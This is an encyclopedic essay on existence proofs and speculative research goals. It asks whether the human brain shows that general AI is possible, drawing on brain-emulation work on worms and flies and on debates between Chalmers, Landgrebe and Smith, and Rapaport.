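# Existence proofs and speculative goals in ambitious AI research

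## What an existence proof is and what makes a goal speculative

An existence proof is evidence that something is possible because an instance of it exists. The term comes from mathematics, where it more narrowly means a proof that an object exists, whether or not the proof shows how to find it. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers mostly use the term in the looser sense, and mostly about the brain. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs the AI laboratory DeepMind, calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" for general intelligence, in a conversation published as Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026).

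Many research goals have no such instance. Supporters of these goals argue that reaching them would be valuable and hope that it is also possible. Such goals are speculative, a word that needs care because scientists also use it as an insult. Mathematics is the easiest place to start because the difference between knowing that something exists and knowing how to find it is exact there.

### Existence without a method

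An irrational number, such as √2, is one that cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. An irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives the standard short proof.

Let x be √2 raised to the power √2. If x is rational, the proof is finished, because x is an irrational number raised to an irrational power. If x is irrational, consider x raised to the power √2. Exponents multiply, so the result is √2 raised to the power √2 × √2, which is √2 squared, or 2, a rational number. So one of two pairs, either √2 and √2 or x and √2, consists of irrational numbers that give a rational result when the first is raised to the power of the second.

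By ordinary logic this is airtight. Yet someone who has followed every step still cannot say which pair works. To choose, they would have to know whether x is rational, and the proof never settles that. (It took a much harder theorem, from the early 1930s, to show that x is irrational and that the second pair is the right one.)

A different proof does give an example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* uses √2 and the base-2 logarithm of 9. Raising √2 to the power of that logarithm gives √9, which is 3. The logarithm is irrational because, if it equalled a fraction m/n, then 2^m would equal 9^n, and an even number would equal an odd one.

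Constructive mathematicians read "there exists" as "we can construct", so they accept an existence proof only if it shows how to construct the object. Hermann Weyl's complaint that other existence proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location" is reasonable even if one accepts those proofs.

Even when we have a method for finding something that must exist, the search may take too long to be practical. Suppose someone has proved that an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s cannot be all 0s. We can then look for a 1 by checking the terms in order. Classical mathematicians conclude that this search must succeed, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, nothing guarantees that it will do so before the end of the universe.

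### Instances in the world

The empirical sense of "existence proof" rests on a simpler inference, that whatever is actual is possible. Most philosophers accept it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality*, which adds that the actual world is a poor guide to unrealised possibilities. An instance therefore proves that something is possible, but the lack of one proves little, since every invention once lacked an instance.

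A natural example is an instance found in nature that already does what a research programme aims to do. The proof about √2 shows that a suitable pair exists without identifying it, whereas an engineer with a natural example has the thing itself, and can weigh it and take it apart, but doesn't know how to make another.

An existing example also proves only that things of its own kind are possible, so whether it shows that a goal is achievable depends on how people describe the goal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, roughly means an AI system that can do virtually all the cognitive work humans can, but definitions differ. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) reports that Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, wanted a machine that could automate most of the tasks people do for pay. Hassabis asks for all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He suggests training a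 system only on what people knew in 1910 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He did not think the systems of early 2026 were close to meeting that standard; whether any system meets some looser standard is disputed. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that Nick Bostrom denies that matching human performance requires "general" intelligence at all.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) defines AGI more strictly than any of these. It divides all possible tasks into those that humans can learn and those that no human can, and concludes that humans are not fully general. If AGI means matching the human mind, the brain is an example of the required abilities, though not of a machine that has them. But nothing in nature can learn everything learnable, so defining AGI that way leaves the goal without a natural example.

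### Four claims that a programme may make

People who say that a goal "can be reached" may mean any of four things:

1. The goal is possible in principle: neither logic nor physical law rules it out, whatever the cost and whether or not anyone knows how.
2. People can build it.
3. The method they have chosen leads there.
4. That method will get there within a given budget and time.

A flying bird proves that a body heavier than air can fly. It leaves open whether people can build a machine that flies, whether flapping wings are the way to do it, and whether the inventor will succeed before running out of money.

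A goal is feasible when a stated method would reach it with resources and time that people could have, so feasibility requires all four claims. Each claim depends on the ones above it on the list, so reaching the goal on schedule proves them all, and refuting the claim of possibility refutes the rest. Confidence can therefore fall quickly from one claim to the next. Suppose a goal is certainly possible, there is an 80% chance that people can build it, a 50% chance that the chosen method leads there, and a 50% chance that it does so in time, where each probability assumes that the earlier claims hold. The chance of success on schedule is then 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. The 1 comes from the existence proof, which has no bearing on the other three numbers.

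"Possible" has a weaker and a stronger meaning. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, proposed rebuilding physics on the distinction between transformations that can be caused to happen and those that cannot. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) distinguishes a process that the laws of motion permit from a task that is possible. A task is possible only if the laws allow ever better approximations to a "constructor", an object that turns the given input into the desired output and keeps its ability to do so again. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) applies the same standard, requiring that physical law set no limit, short of perfection, on how well something can perform the task in a repeating cycle. For example, the laws of motion permit a glass of lukewarm water to separate by itself into a hot half and a cold half, but no device could make that happen repeatedly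 while leaving the rest of the world unchanged.

Constructor theory is itself conjectural, but the distinction is useful here. A freak event would show only that the laws of physics permit it. Animals and their brains are better evidence, because parents produce them reliably in every generation. But people may still be unable to produce them by other means.

Protein folding shows that a method can work in principle but take far too long to use. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists spent some fifty years looking for a way to predict the shape from the chain. By Hassabis's figures, an average protein has roughly 10^300 possible shapes. A program that could recognise the right shape would eventually find it by checking them all, but this would take longer than the age of the universe. DeepMind's AlphaFold instead learned regularities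 from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over three or four decades, and it could then propose a shape for an unfamiliar protein within seconds. Cells already folded proteins, which established that there were shapes to predict but not which of the two methods would be practical.

Careful writers on AGI keep these claims separate, but not all writers do. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017), written before today's large language models, called the feasibility of AGI "wide open" and added that, even if AGI were feasible in theory, the computing resources might be prohibitive, given the brain's 100 billion neurons. Hassabis is confident that AGI is possible but much less sure how to build it. He expects foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI products, to form the backbone of any AGI. He calls it "an open empirical question" whether making them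 bigger is enough, and he would not be surprised if a few breakthroughs were still missing. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the first claim on the list and argues that AGI is impossible, not merely distant or difficult.

### Kinds of support, from strong to weak

Evidence that a goal is reachable comes in several kinds. One way to rank them is by how much each still requires us to assume.

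1. A working prototype. Somebody has built the thing, by a method they can state, and the open questions concern scale, reliability and cost.
2. A natural example. It settles possibility in principle for whatever it exemplifies.
3. A derivation from accepted theory, that is, a worked-out argument that known laws allow the goal. It is as good as its premises and the steps between them.
4. Partial results. The programme has done something on the way to the goal, and nobody knows whether the remaining steps resemble those already taken.
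5. Expert opinion, which mostly summarises the other kinds and adds a judgement that outsiders cannot easily inspect.
6. Hope. The goal would be worth reaching, and nothing else speaks for it.

A derivation is weaker evidence than a natural example, such as a bird in flight, because one of its premises may be false. In the usual derivation for AGI, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* sets out in order to reject, brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer can in principle do anything a brain does. Anyone who doubts that all physical systems are computable can reject the second step. The argument also draws on the universal approximation theorems, which state, roughly, that for any continuous function, some neural network approximates it as closely as one likes. These theorems are existence proofs in the mathematical sense. They establish that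 a suitable network exists, but don't guarantee that any training procedure will find it. However, a derivation can cover things that have no natural example, and it can supply quantities that a natural example leaves unclear.

How much partial results should count is more debatable. They are weaker evidence than a natural example that a goal is possible at all. But they provide evidence about the chosen method, which a natural example may not, and a programme with a good run of partial results may deserve more money than one with a natural example and no progress. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) argues that early empirical success is a legitimate reason to keep working on an idea well before it is a reason to accept the idea as true.

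### What "speculative" means

A goal is speculative if there is no instance of it and no worked-out argument from accepted theory that it can be reached. It lacks the first three kinds of support, so the belief that it can be reached depends on partial results, expert opinion or hope.

"Speculative" describes the state of the evidence and does not mean "impossible", or even "unlikely". Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is not a speculative goal, because Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it cannot be done. A goal is speculative until someone shows that it is possible, by producing an instance or a sound derivation, or proves that it is impossible. Proofs of impossibility are usually harder to get, since they have to cover every method and a single success refutes them. A goal may therefore stay speculative for a very long time, which does not by itself show whether it can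 be achieved.

Philosophers have tried to define speculation more generally. Peter Achinstein proposes that a hypothesis is a speculation for a person if that person does not know that there is evidence for it. Whether a hypothesis is speculative then depends largely on what counts as evidence. On the common Bayesian account, any fact that raises the probability of a hypothesis is evidence for it, so one encouraging laboratory result would be enough to make the hypothesis no longer speculative. Achinstein thinks this standard is too weak. He requires a probability above one half that an explanation connects the fact and the hypothesis, and few partial results in an ambitious programme would meet that requirement.

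In *Speculation*, a review of Achinstein's book of the same name, Schindler objects that Achinstein's definition depends on who is speaking. Under it, someone who has never looked at the evidence for man-made climate change would be speculating about it, though "ignorant" would be the right word. Schindler also finds it absurd that the definition makes Newton's law of gravitation a speculation, and would keep the term for theorising with little or no evidence. The first objection is a good reason to judge a goal by the evidence available to the field, not by what a particular enthusiast or critic knows. The second is a reminder that speculation comes in degrees. A goal with ten years of partial results is less speculative than one with none, even if both lack an instance and a derivation.

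### Working on an idea without believing it

None of this determines what anyone should work on. Philosophers of science distinguish accepting an idea, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. Duerr and Fischer start from Achinstein's definition, in which pursuing a hypothesis includes stating it precisely, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them, but not believing it or even thinking it probable. The standards of argument therefore differ. Scientists properly rely on analogy when they choose what to try next, even though it is a poor reason to accept a theory.

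Whitt (1990), in *Theory Pursuit*, describes nineteenth-century chemists who spent their careers developing John Dalton's atomic theory but declined to accept it. Edward Frankland did not want people to think he was a "blind believer" in atoms and said he used the theory "as a useful ladder". A researcher today can work on AGI, or a far more speculative goal, in the same frame of mind.

Judgements about what is worth pursuing can also be wrong. In the 1880s the chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff considered the kinetic-molecular theory, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules. He compared its results to an investment return that barely reached the 4% interest rate of the time, and decided that the theory was not worth pursuing. It is now a standard topic in introductory physics textbooks.

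## The case that the human brain shows general AI is possible

The human brain is a physical object, and it enables a person to learn to cook, argue in court or do physics. A physical object can therefore be generally intelligent. The conclusion that a computer can be too requires a further premise about what computers can imitate, and AI researchers have relied on some version of that premise since the field began.

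### From Dartmouth to DeepMind

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten men to study artificial intelligence at a college in New Hampshire. They started from what they called a conjecture, that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Their reason for using computers was that if any machine can do a job, a programmer can make a computer simulate that machine. They thought the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

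The conjecture could be false even though brains are intelligent. Good judgement, for example, may be an ability that brains have but nobody can describe precisely. Later versions of the argument avoid this difficulty by describing the brain's parts rather than intelligence itself.

Hassabis treats the human brain as an existence proof for general intelligence. In Hassabis and Manyika, he argues that we won't know for sure that a machine is fully general until it matches everything the brain can do. As evidence that the brain is general, he notes that people, whose minds evolved for hunting and gathering, went on to invent the scientific method, telescopes, jets and computers.

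He also describes the brain as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any algorithm given unlimited time and memory. In theory, a brain could therefore learn anything computable. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a clerk with enough paper could also carry out any program by hand, but might take a billion years and need not understand it. Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree.

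### The argument step by step

The general argument is the usual derivation for AGI, written out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is a physical system, and its physical workings produce human intelligence.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system.
3. So a computer can, in principle, do what a brain does.

The premise about simulation is a form of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a precise definition of what a person can calculate by following rules, and the two definitions turned out to be equivalent. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea to nature, proposing that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The principle is a conjecture. It depends on the laws of nature, so mathematics alone can't prove it, and a single physical process that no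 computer could reproduce would refute it.

Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind. An ordinary computer can calculate whatever a quantum computer can, but the known methods may take exponentially longer, so simulating large quantum systems may be possible only in principle. Hassabis suspects that ordinary computers can do better than this, and conjectures that they can model most natural systems. He reasons that natural things have stable structures that survived over time, so there should be patterns for a neural network to learn. His examples are AlphaFold and video models that learned from a few billion videos how liquids flow and how light reflects. These results show that ordinary computers can approximate more of nature than Hassabis and his colleagues had expected, but they are far from showing that ordinary computers can approximate all of it.

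The conclusion also depends on what it means to "do what a brain does". Although a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, a simulated calculator gives real answers, and people who accept the argument think intelligence is like calculation in this respect.

### A good enough copy

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a version that doesn't require perfect simulation of anything. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out what he calls the emulation argument:

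1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to them. Emulating it means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. "Defeaters" are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

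Chalmers's argument requires only an approximate copy of the brain. A copy of a mathematician's brain has to be about as good at mathematics as she is, but it need not find the same proof at the same time. Someone who rejects the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, believing that some exotic process somewhere in the universe can't be computed, could therefore still accept the argument.

If computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, then emulating a brain is possible in principle. Chalmers also goes further than this general argument, claiming that people will be able to build such an emulation within centuries. He bases this on the progress of biology and computing, to which he sees no limit. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

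Chalmers considers several objections, including different arguments by J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose that no computer program can match human thought. He replies that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer. If the brain exploits some non-computable quantum process, as Penrose holds, engineers could build a device that exploits it too. This reply works, but if Penrose is right, the brain is still a natural example for some kind of artificial intelligence but no longer for intelligent software.

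John Searle and Ned Block object that a system could behave exactly as we do yet have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, which is reasonable when the question is what machines can do. He takes more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical affects what the brain does. He thinks the evidence for this is weak but doesn't consider the question settled.

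### The smallest brain

If a good enough copy of a brain would be intelligent, a good enough copy of a worm's nervous system should behave like a worm. *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the traditional count. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986, after spending about fifteen years tracing neurons by hand through electron micrographs. Researchers have been trying to simulate the worm ever since.

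Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* recounts how little progress researchers have made in simulating a nematode. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. The team didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the whole animal, started in 2011. That year David Dalrymple, who was working on a rival project, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025.

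The main problem is that a connectome leaves out most of what one needs to know. It records which neurons connect, but not how strong the connections are, how easily each neuron fires or how any of this changes as the animal learns. Electron microscopes work on slices of dead tissue. Researchers traditionally measure a living neuron's electrical properties by attaching electrodes to it, which is feasible for about three neurons at a time.

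*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in living worms and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release signalling molecules outside their synapses, the junctions between them. According to the report, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also differ from one worm to another. Worms behave normally despite these differences, so an emulation presumably need not copy every synapse, but nobody knows which details it can leave out.

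The newer BAAIWorm (2024) simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, along with its body and surroundings, and the simulated worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers about 15 neurons that control movement and reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forward and reversing. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The group's scaling trend implies that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

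Those trained networks also illustrate a distinction that Zanichelli and colleagues draw between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. No model of the worm yet reproduces all of its behaviour, which includes learning and sleep-like states, and none accounts for neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules that the worm relies on heavily.

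### The fly

The fruit fly has a far larger brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and in 2024 an international consortium published its complete connectome. Philip Shiu, a researcher on that project, turned the wiring into a computer model with very simple neurons. When he stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis. Later experiments confirmed most of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming. According to Asterisk, Shiu calls the model extremely simplified.

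In March 2026 the company Eon showed a video of a simulated fly body controlled by a brain model that builds on Shiu's. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* describes several behaviours driven by the emulated brain. Tangermann's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* (2026) reports that the researcher Alex Wissner-Gross went further and called it "a copy of a biological brain".

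A simulated body's convincing walk is poor evidence that the nervous system model connected to it produces the walking. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body through a neural network they trained to translate between the two. The body walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training.

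*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) removed this source of doubt by using a network without any training. The researchers built the network of 172,433 neurons from the wiring of one fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the settings of Shiu's model, and connected the network to a simulated body by two fixed rules. One rule converted smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and the other converted activity in the leg neurons into movement. In nine walled arenas, the simulated flies reached 95% of the odour sources. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, keeping each neuron's number of connections, the flies reached only 18%. When they replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated start, without sensory feedback, the figure was 2%.

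The real wiring matters, but less than the 95% suggests. The hand-written movement rule calculates each turn from the difference in smell between left and right, and the network mainly supplies this rule with a single number for how attractive the odour is. When the researchers removed the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that handles learning about odours, the flies reached none of the three sources in a test arena. When the researchers then held that number constant, the same flies reached all three.

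The network also differs from a living fly in several ways. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 neural pathways whose function is known, and seven passed outright. Some of the others worked only after the researchers added features missing from the wiring diagram, such as an electrical connection or background activity. Any odour activated 68% of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. The simulated fly could learn to avoid an odour, but the learning didn't depend on smelling it until the researchers reduced one class of connections to 15% of its strength.

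These results bear mostly on emulation as a method. Researchers have not managed to emulate worms and flies because they lack the data. Nobody has found a process in these animals that can't be computed, so the failures give little reason to doubt that emulating a brain is possible in principle, though they do give reason to doubt that it will happen soon. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, some 500,000 times as many as in Minnick and colleagues' network. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* nevertheless reports that scientists consider human brain emulation a matter of "when, not if", and likely a few decades away. That view is an extrapolation, since nobody has fully emulated any animal yet. AI companies don't depend on emulation, because they are building AGI by other means.

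### How general the example is

Some critics accept that the brain is physical but deny that it is general. Roman Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut these fibres in an infant and reconnected them in a fixed but random order, the brain would still receive the same information. But LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

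The AI researcher François Chollet argues that human abilities are broad but fitted to the problems that humans face. He cites experiments in which people were good at finding a short route through a set of points. When asked for the longest route, they did worse than a simple rule of always going next to the farthest point.

These examples don't undermine the more modest goal of matching human abilities, because that goal doesn't require an AI to see through a scrambled optic nerve, which no human could do. LeCun says that there is no such thing as AGI but allows that "there may be such a thing as human-level AI".

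### Beyond the human level

Nature contains no example of general intelligence above the human level. Machines have beaten the best humans at particular tasks, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did at the board game Go in 2016, but that is narrow skill. Emulating a human brain wouldn't be enough to exceed the human level either, because a perfect copy of an average person would only be as intelligent as an average person. Chalmers points out that, beyond a certain point, emulating brains better doesn't produce more intelligent systems.

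There are several arguments that human-level AI could lead to something better, and the simplest is about speed. A human-level system running 100 times as fast as a brain would do a year's thinking in under four days. This argument assumes that the hardware can run the system that fast, and that thinking is what holds the work up. If a biologist has to wait a month for cells to grow, a faster mind saves little time. Speed also doesn't obviously add new abilities. People cope badly with four-dimensional space, and thinking faster might not change that. Chalmers doesn't count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence.

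A second argument is that software can be copied. Training a scientist takes decades, whereas a second copy of a human-level program needs only more hardware. Research institutes and companies are close to a natural example of what many copies could do, since they do things that no individual could. But the comparison holds only if the work divides well, the copies coordinate, and they differ enough from one another. A human team benefits from members who know different things and notice one another's mistakes, while a thousand identical copies would start with the same blind spots. Yampolskiy expects machines to have an advantage here, because a skill that one system has learned could in theory be transferred to another, which is hard to do between people.

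The argument from size is that human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on food, whereas a computer can fill a building. If bigger brains made our ancestors more intelligent, still bigger artificial ones might surpass us. This assumes that the trend continues beyond the human range and that the additional parts are usefully organised. Having more neurons is evidently not enough. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 257 billion neurons for the elephant, about three times the human figure, but most of these are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to control movement. The elephant therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that the location of the extra neurons matters a great deal.

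Chalmers's own argument depends on how people build the first human-level AI. He calls a method extendible if it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, whereas having children is not. If an extendible method reaches the human level, it should soon produce systems beyond that level, unless humans happen to be at or near a limit. Chalmers finds such a coincidence implausible, and it does seem implausible, though the brain itself is not evidence against it.

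Getting far beyond the human level requires one more assumption, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing their successors. Chalmers acknowledges that this assumption may be false. Suppose one generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the next gains 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would keep increasing, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

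## The case that the brain shows no such thing

Some critics accept that the brain is physical but deny that it shows AGI is possible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a defence of their 2022 book, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that a computer could be intelligent only if somebody gave it an adequate mathematical model of human intelligence, and that nobody can obtain one. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) allow that a suitable program exists but claim to have proved that nobody could find it by learning from examples of human behaviour, because the search would take far too long.

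### No model, no machine

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists. They argue that computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what the system does.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems. A complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts affect one another in ways that depend on context, and its range of possible states changes over time. In a conversation, for example, each remark can change what the speakers want from it, so a reply that made sense a minute ago may no longer do so. They think that human intelligence comes from such a system, made up of the whole person in natural and social surroundings, and that mathematics can model complex systems only partially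 and for limited purposes.

The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. One person who throws a die 10,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 10,000 people who throw once each. More exactly, a system is ergodic if every set of states that it can neither enter nor leave has probability 0 or 1, so that it doesn't split into separate regions. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system the time average of a quantity X, which is

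(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt,

almost always approaches the expected value E[X] as the time T grows. In a non-ergodic process the two can differ, and what happens along one path may depend on where it started.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. In each round of a bet, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The expected factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had. Her wealth therefore shrinks by about 5% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

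If a huge number of players start with $100 each, they will have an average of about $13,150 after 100 rounds. The median player will have 52 cents, and only about one player in seven will have made money. A few enormous winners pull up the average, so the other players can learn almost nothing from it about their own prospects.

This matters for AI because a machine-learning system adjusts itself to make few errors on its training examples. Its training error rate is a good guide to its later performance if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases with the same frequencies. Landgrebe and Smith argue that when the underlying process is non-ergodic, later cases will come from a different distribution, so a low training error rate doesn't guarantee good performance on them. They think human behaviour and its surroundings are always non-ergodic, and conclude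 that nobody can collect an adequate sample.

The gamble supports this argument less than it seems to. It is non-ergodic, yet a coin and two numbers describe it completely, and anyone can work out the probability of any result. Taking logarithms even removes the non-ergodicity, because the logarithm of the growth factor has the same average over one player's rounds as over many players. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems are not as simple as this example. That may be true, but then non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent us from modelling a process. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that brains and societies lack regularities that a model could use.

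A system can also succeed without any guarantee that it will. Someone who grows up in a village and moves to a city meets situations unlike any she has known, and usually copes. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they say that this ability is intelligence. So at least one physical system can do this, relying only on its past and its inherited structure.

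Their book also made a claim that is easier to check. In his review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) quotes them as saying that it was impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. He thought ChatGPT arguably did this already, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. Later chatbots have made the claim harder to defend, at least for ordinary conversations.

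### What the theorems leave out

Landgrebe and Smith also reply to two theoretical arguments for AGI. One appeals to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer, which compute functions of the form

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b).

The network multiplies the inputs x by weights A, adds b, applies a fixed curve σ to each result, and combines the results using weights C. In the general form of the theorem, σ can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. Then for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε, there is a network whose output stays within ε of f on the whole set. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network comes as close to it as we like.

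Landgrebe and Smith point out three limits:

1. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training on finite data will find them.
2. It covers a fixed function on a bounded set of inputs, whereas the situations that arise in nature are open-ended and keep changing.
3. It assumes that there is a stable function to approximate. Human behaviour may not provide one, since the same person can answer the same question differently on different days.

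The objection about training is right, but the objections about open-ended situations and unstable behaviour are less convincing. A person's inputs are numerous but bounded, because signals of limited strength arrive through a limited number of nerve fibres over a limited lifetime. If an answer depends on what happened earlier, we can treat the person's history as part of the input. A stable function may then exist, but it would be very hard to learn, because everyone's history is different and never repeats.

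The other theoretical argument is that a computer could simulate the brain's physics. Landgrebe and Smith state it in quantum-mechanical terms. An isolated system evolves according to the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and so determines how it changes. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer could calculate this evolution for a brain. They make three replies:

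1. The principle is a conjecture. They add that modern physics doesn't support it, because physicists have good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised settings.
2. The computer would need the Hamiltonian and the starting state. A brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Nobody has such a model or could measure the starting state.
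3. Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system. It wouldn't predict what an open environment will do next.

If an approximate copy of the brain is good enough, as Chalmers argues, it matters less that the principle is a conjecture. The reply about prediction fails because brains can't predict an open environment exactly either, and an exact simulation of a person would handle surprises as well as the person does.

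The lack of data is a more serious problem. Researchers still can't measure everything they need to emulate a worm with 302 neurons, let alone 10^26 particles. An approximate copy would need far less detail. Rapaport illustrates this with an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a hot-air balloonist has no use for a description of every atom of gas in the balloon. But nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation can leave out.

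Landgrebe and Smith also concede in this reply that their view is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, though they write that nobody can obtain the model. So although they call AGI impossible, they are denying that people can build it, and their reply does not show that logic or physical law rules it out.

### Whether builders need a model

Rapaport, a computer scientist and a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, breaks the book's argument into numbered steps. The important ones are that the brain is a complex system, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, and that it is mathematically impossible to model complex systems well enough to predict them. He grants the first, at least for the sake of argument, and disputes the rest.

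Rapaport objects to the claim of mathematical impossibility because "cannot" may mean either that no mathematics known today will do the job or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the latter and give the halting problem as a model. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The usual proof supposes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about complex systems. According to Rapaport, they mostly show that existing methods fail, and often say so, with phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model".

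They think new methods won't help because the necessary advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. He is right that citing physicists doesn't prove the point. But past unforeseen discoveries are only a weak reason to expect the particular one that AGI would need.

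The claim that engineers must emulate the brain is easier to dispute. People often build things they can't fully model. Rapaport's examples are steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves count among the systems that can't be analyzed exactly. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines. A machine also doesn't have to work like the natural thing it replaces. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remarked in 1977 that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

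Landgrebe and Smith point out that drugs and disease can impair thought by disturbing only part of the brain, and infer that intelligence requires the whole system. This is good evidence about brains but much weaker evidence about other designs. Similarly, a petrol car stops when its fuel pump breaks, but an electric car runs without one.

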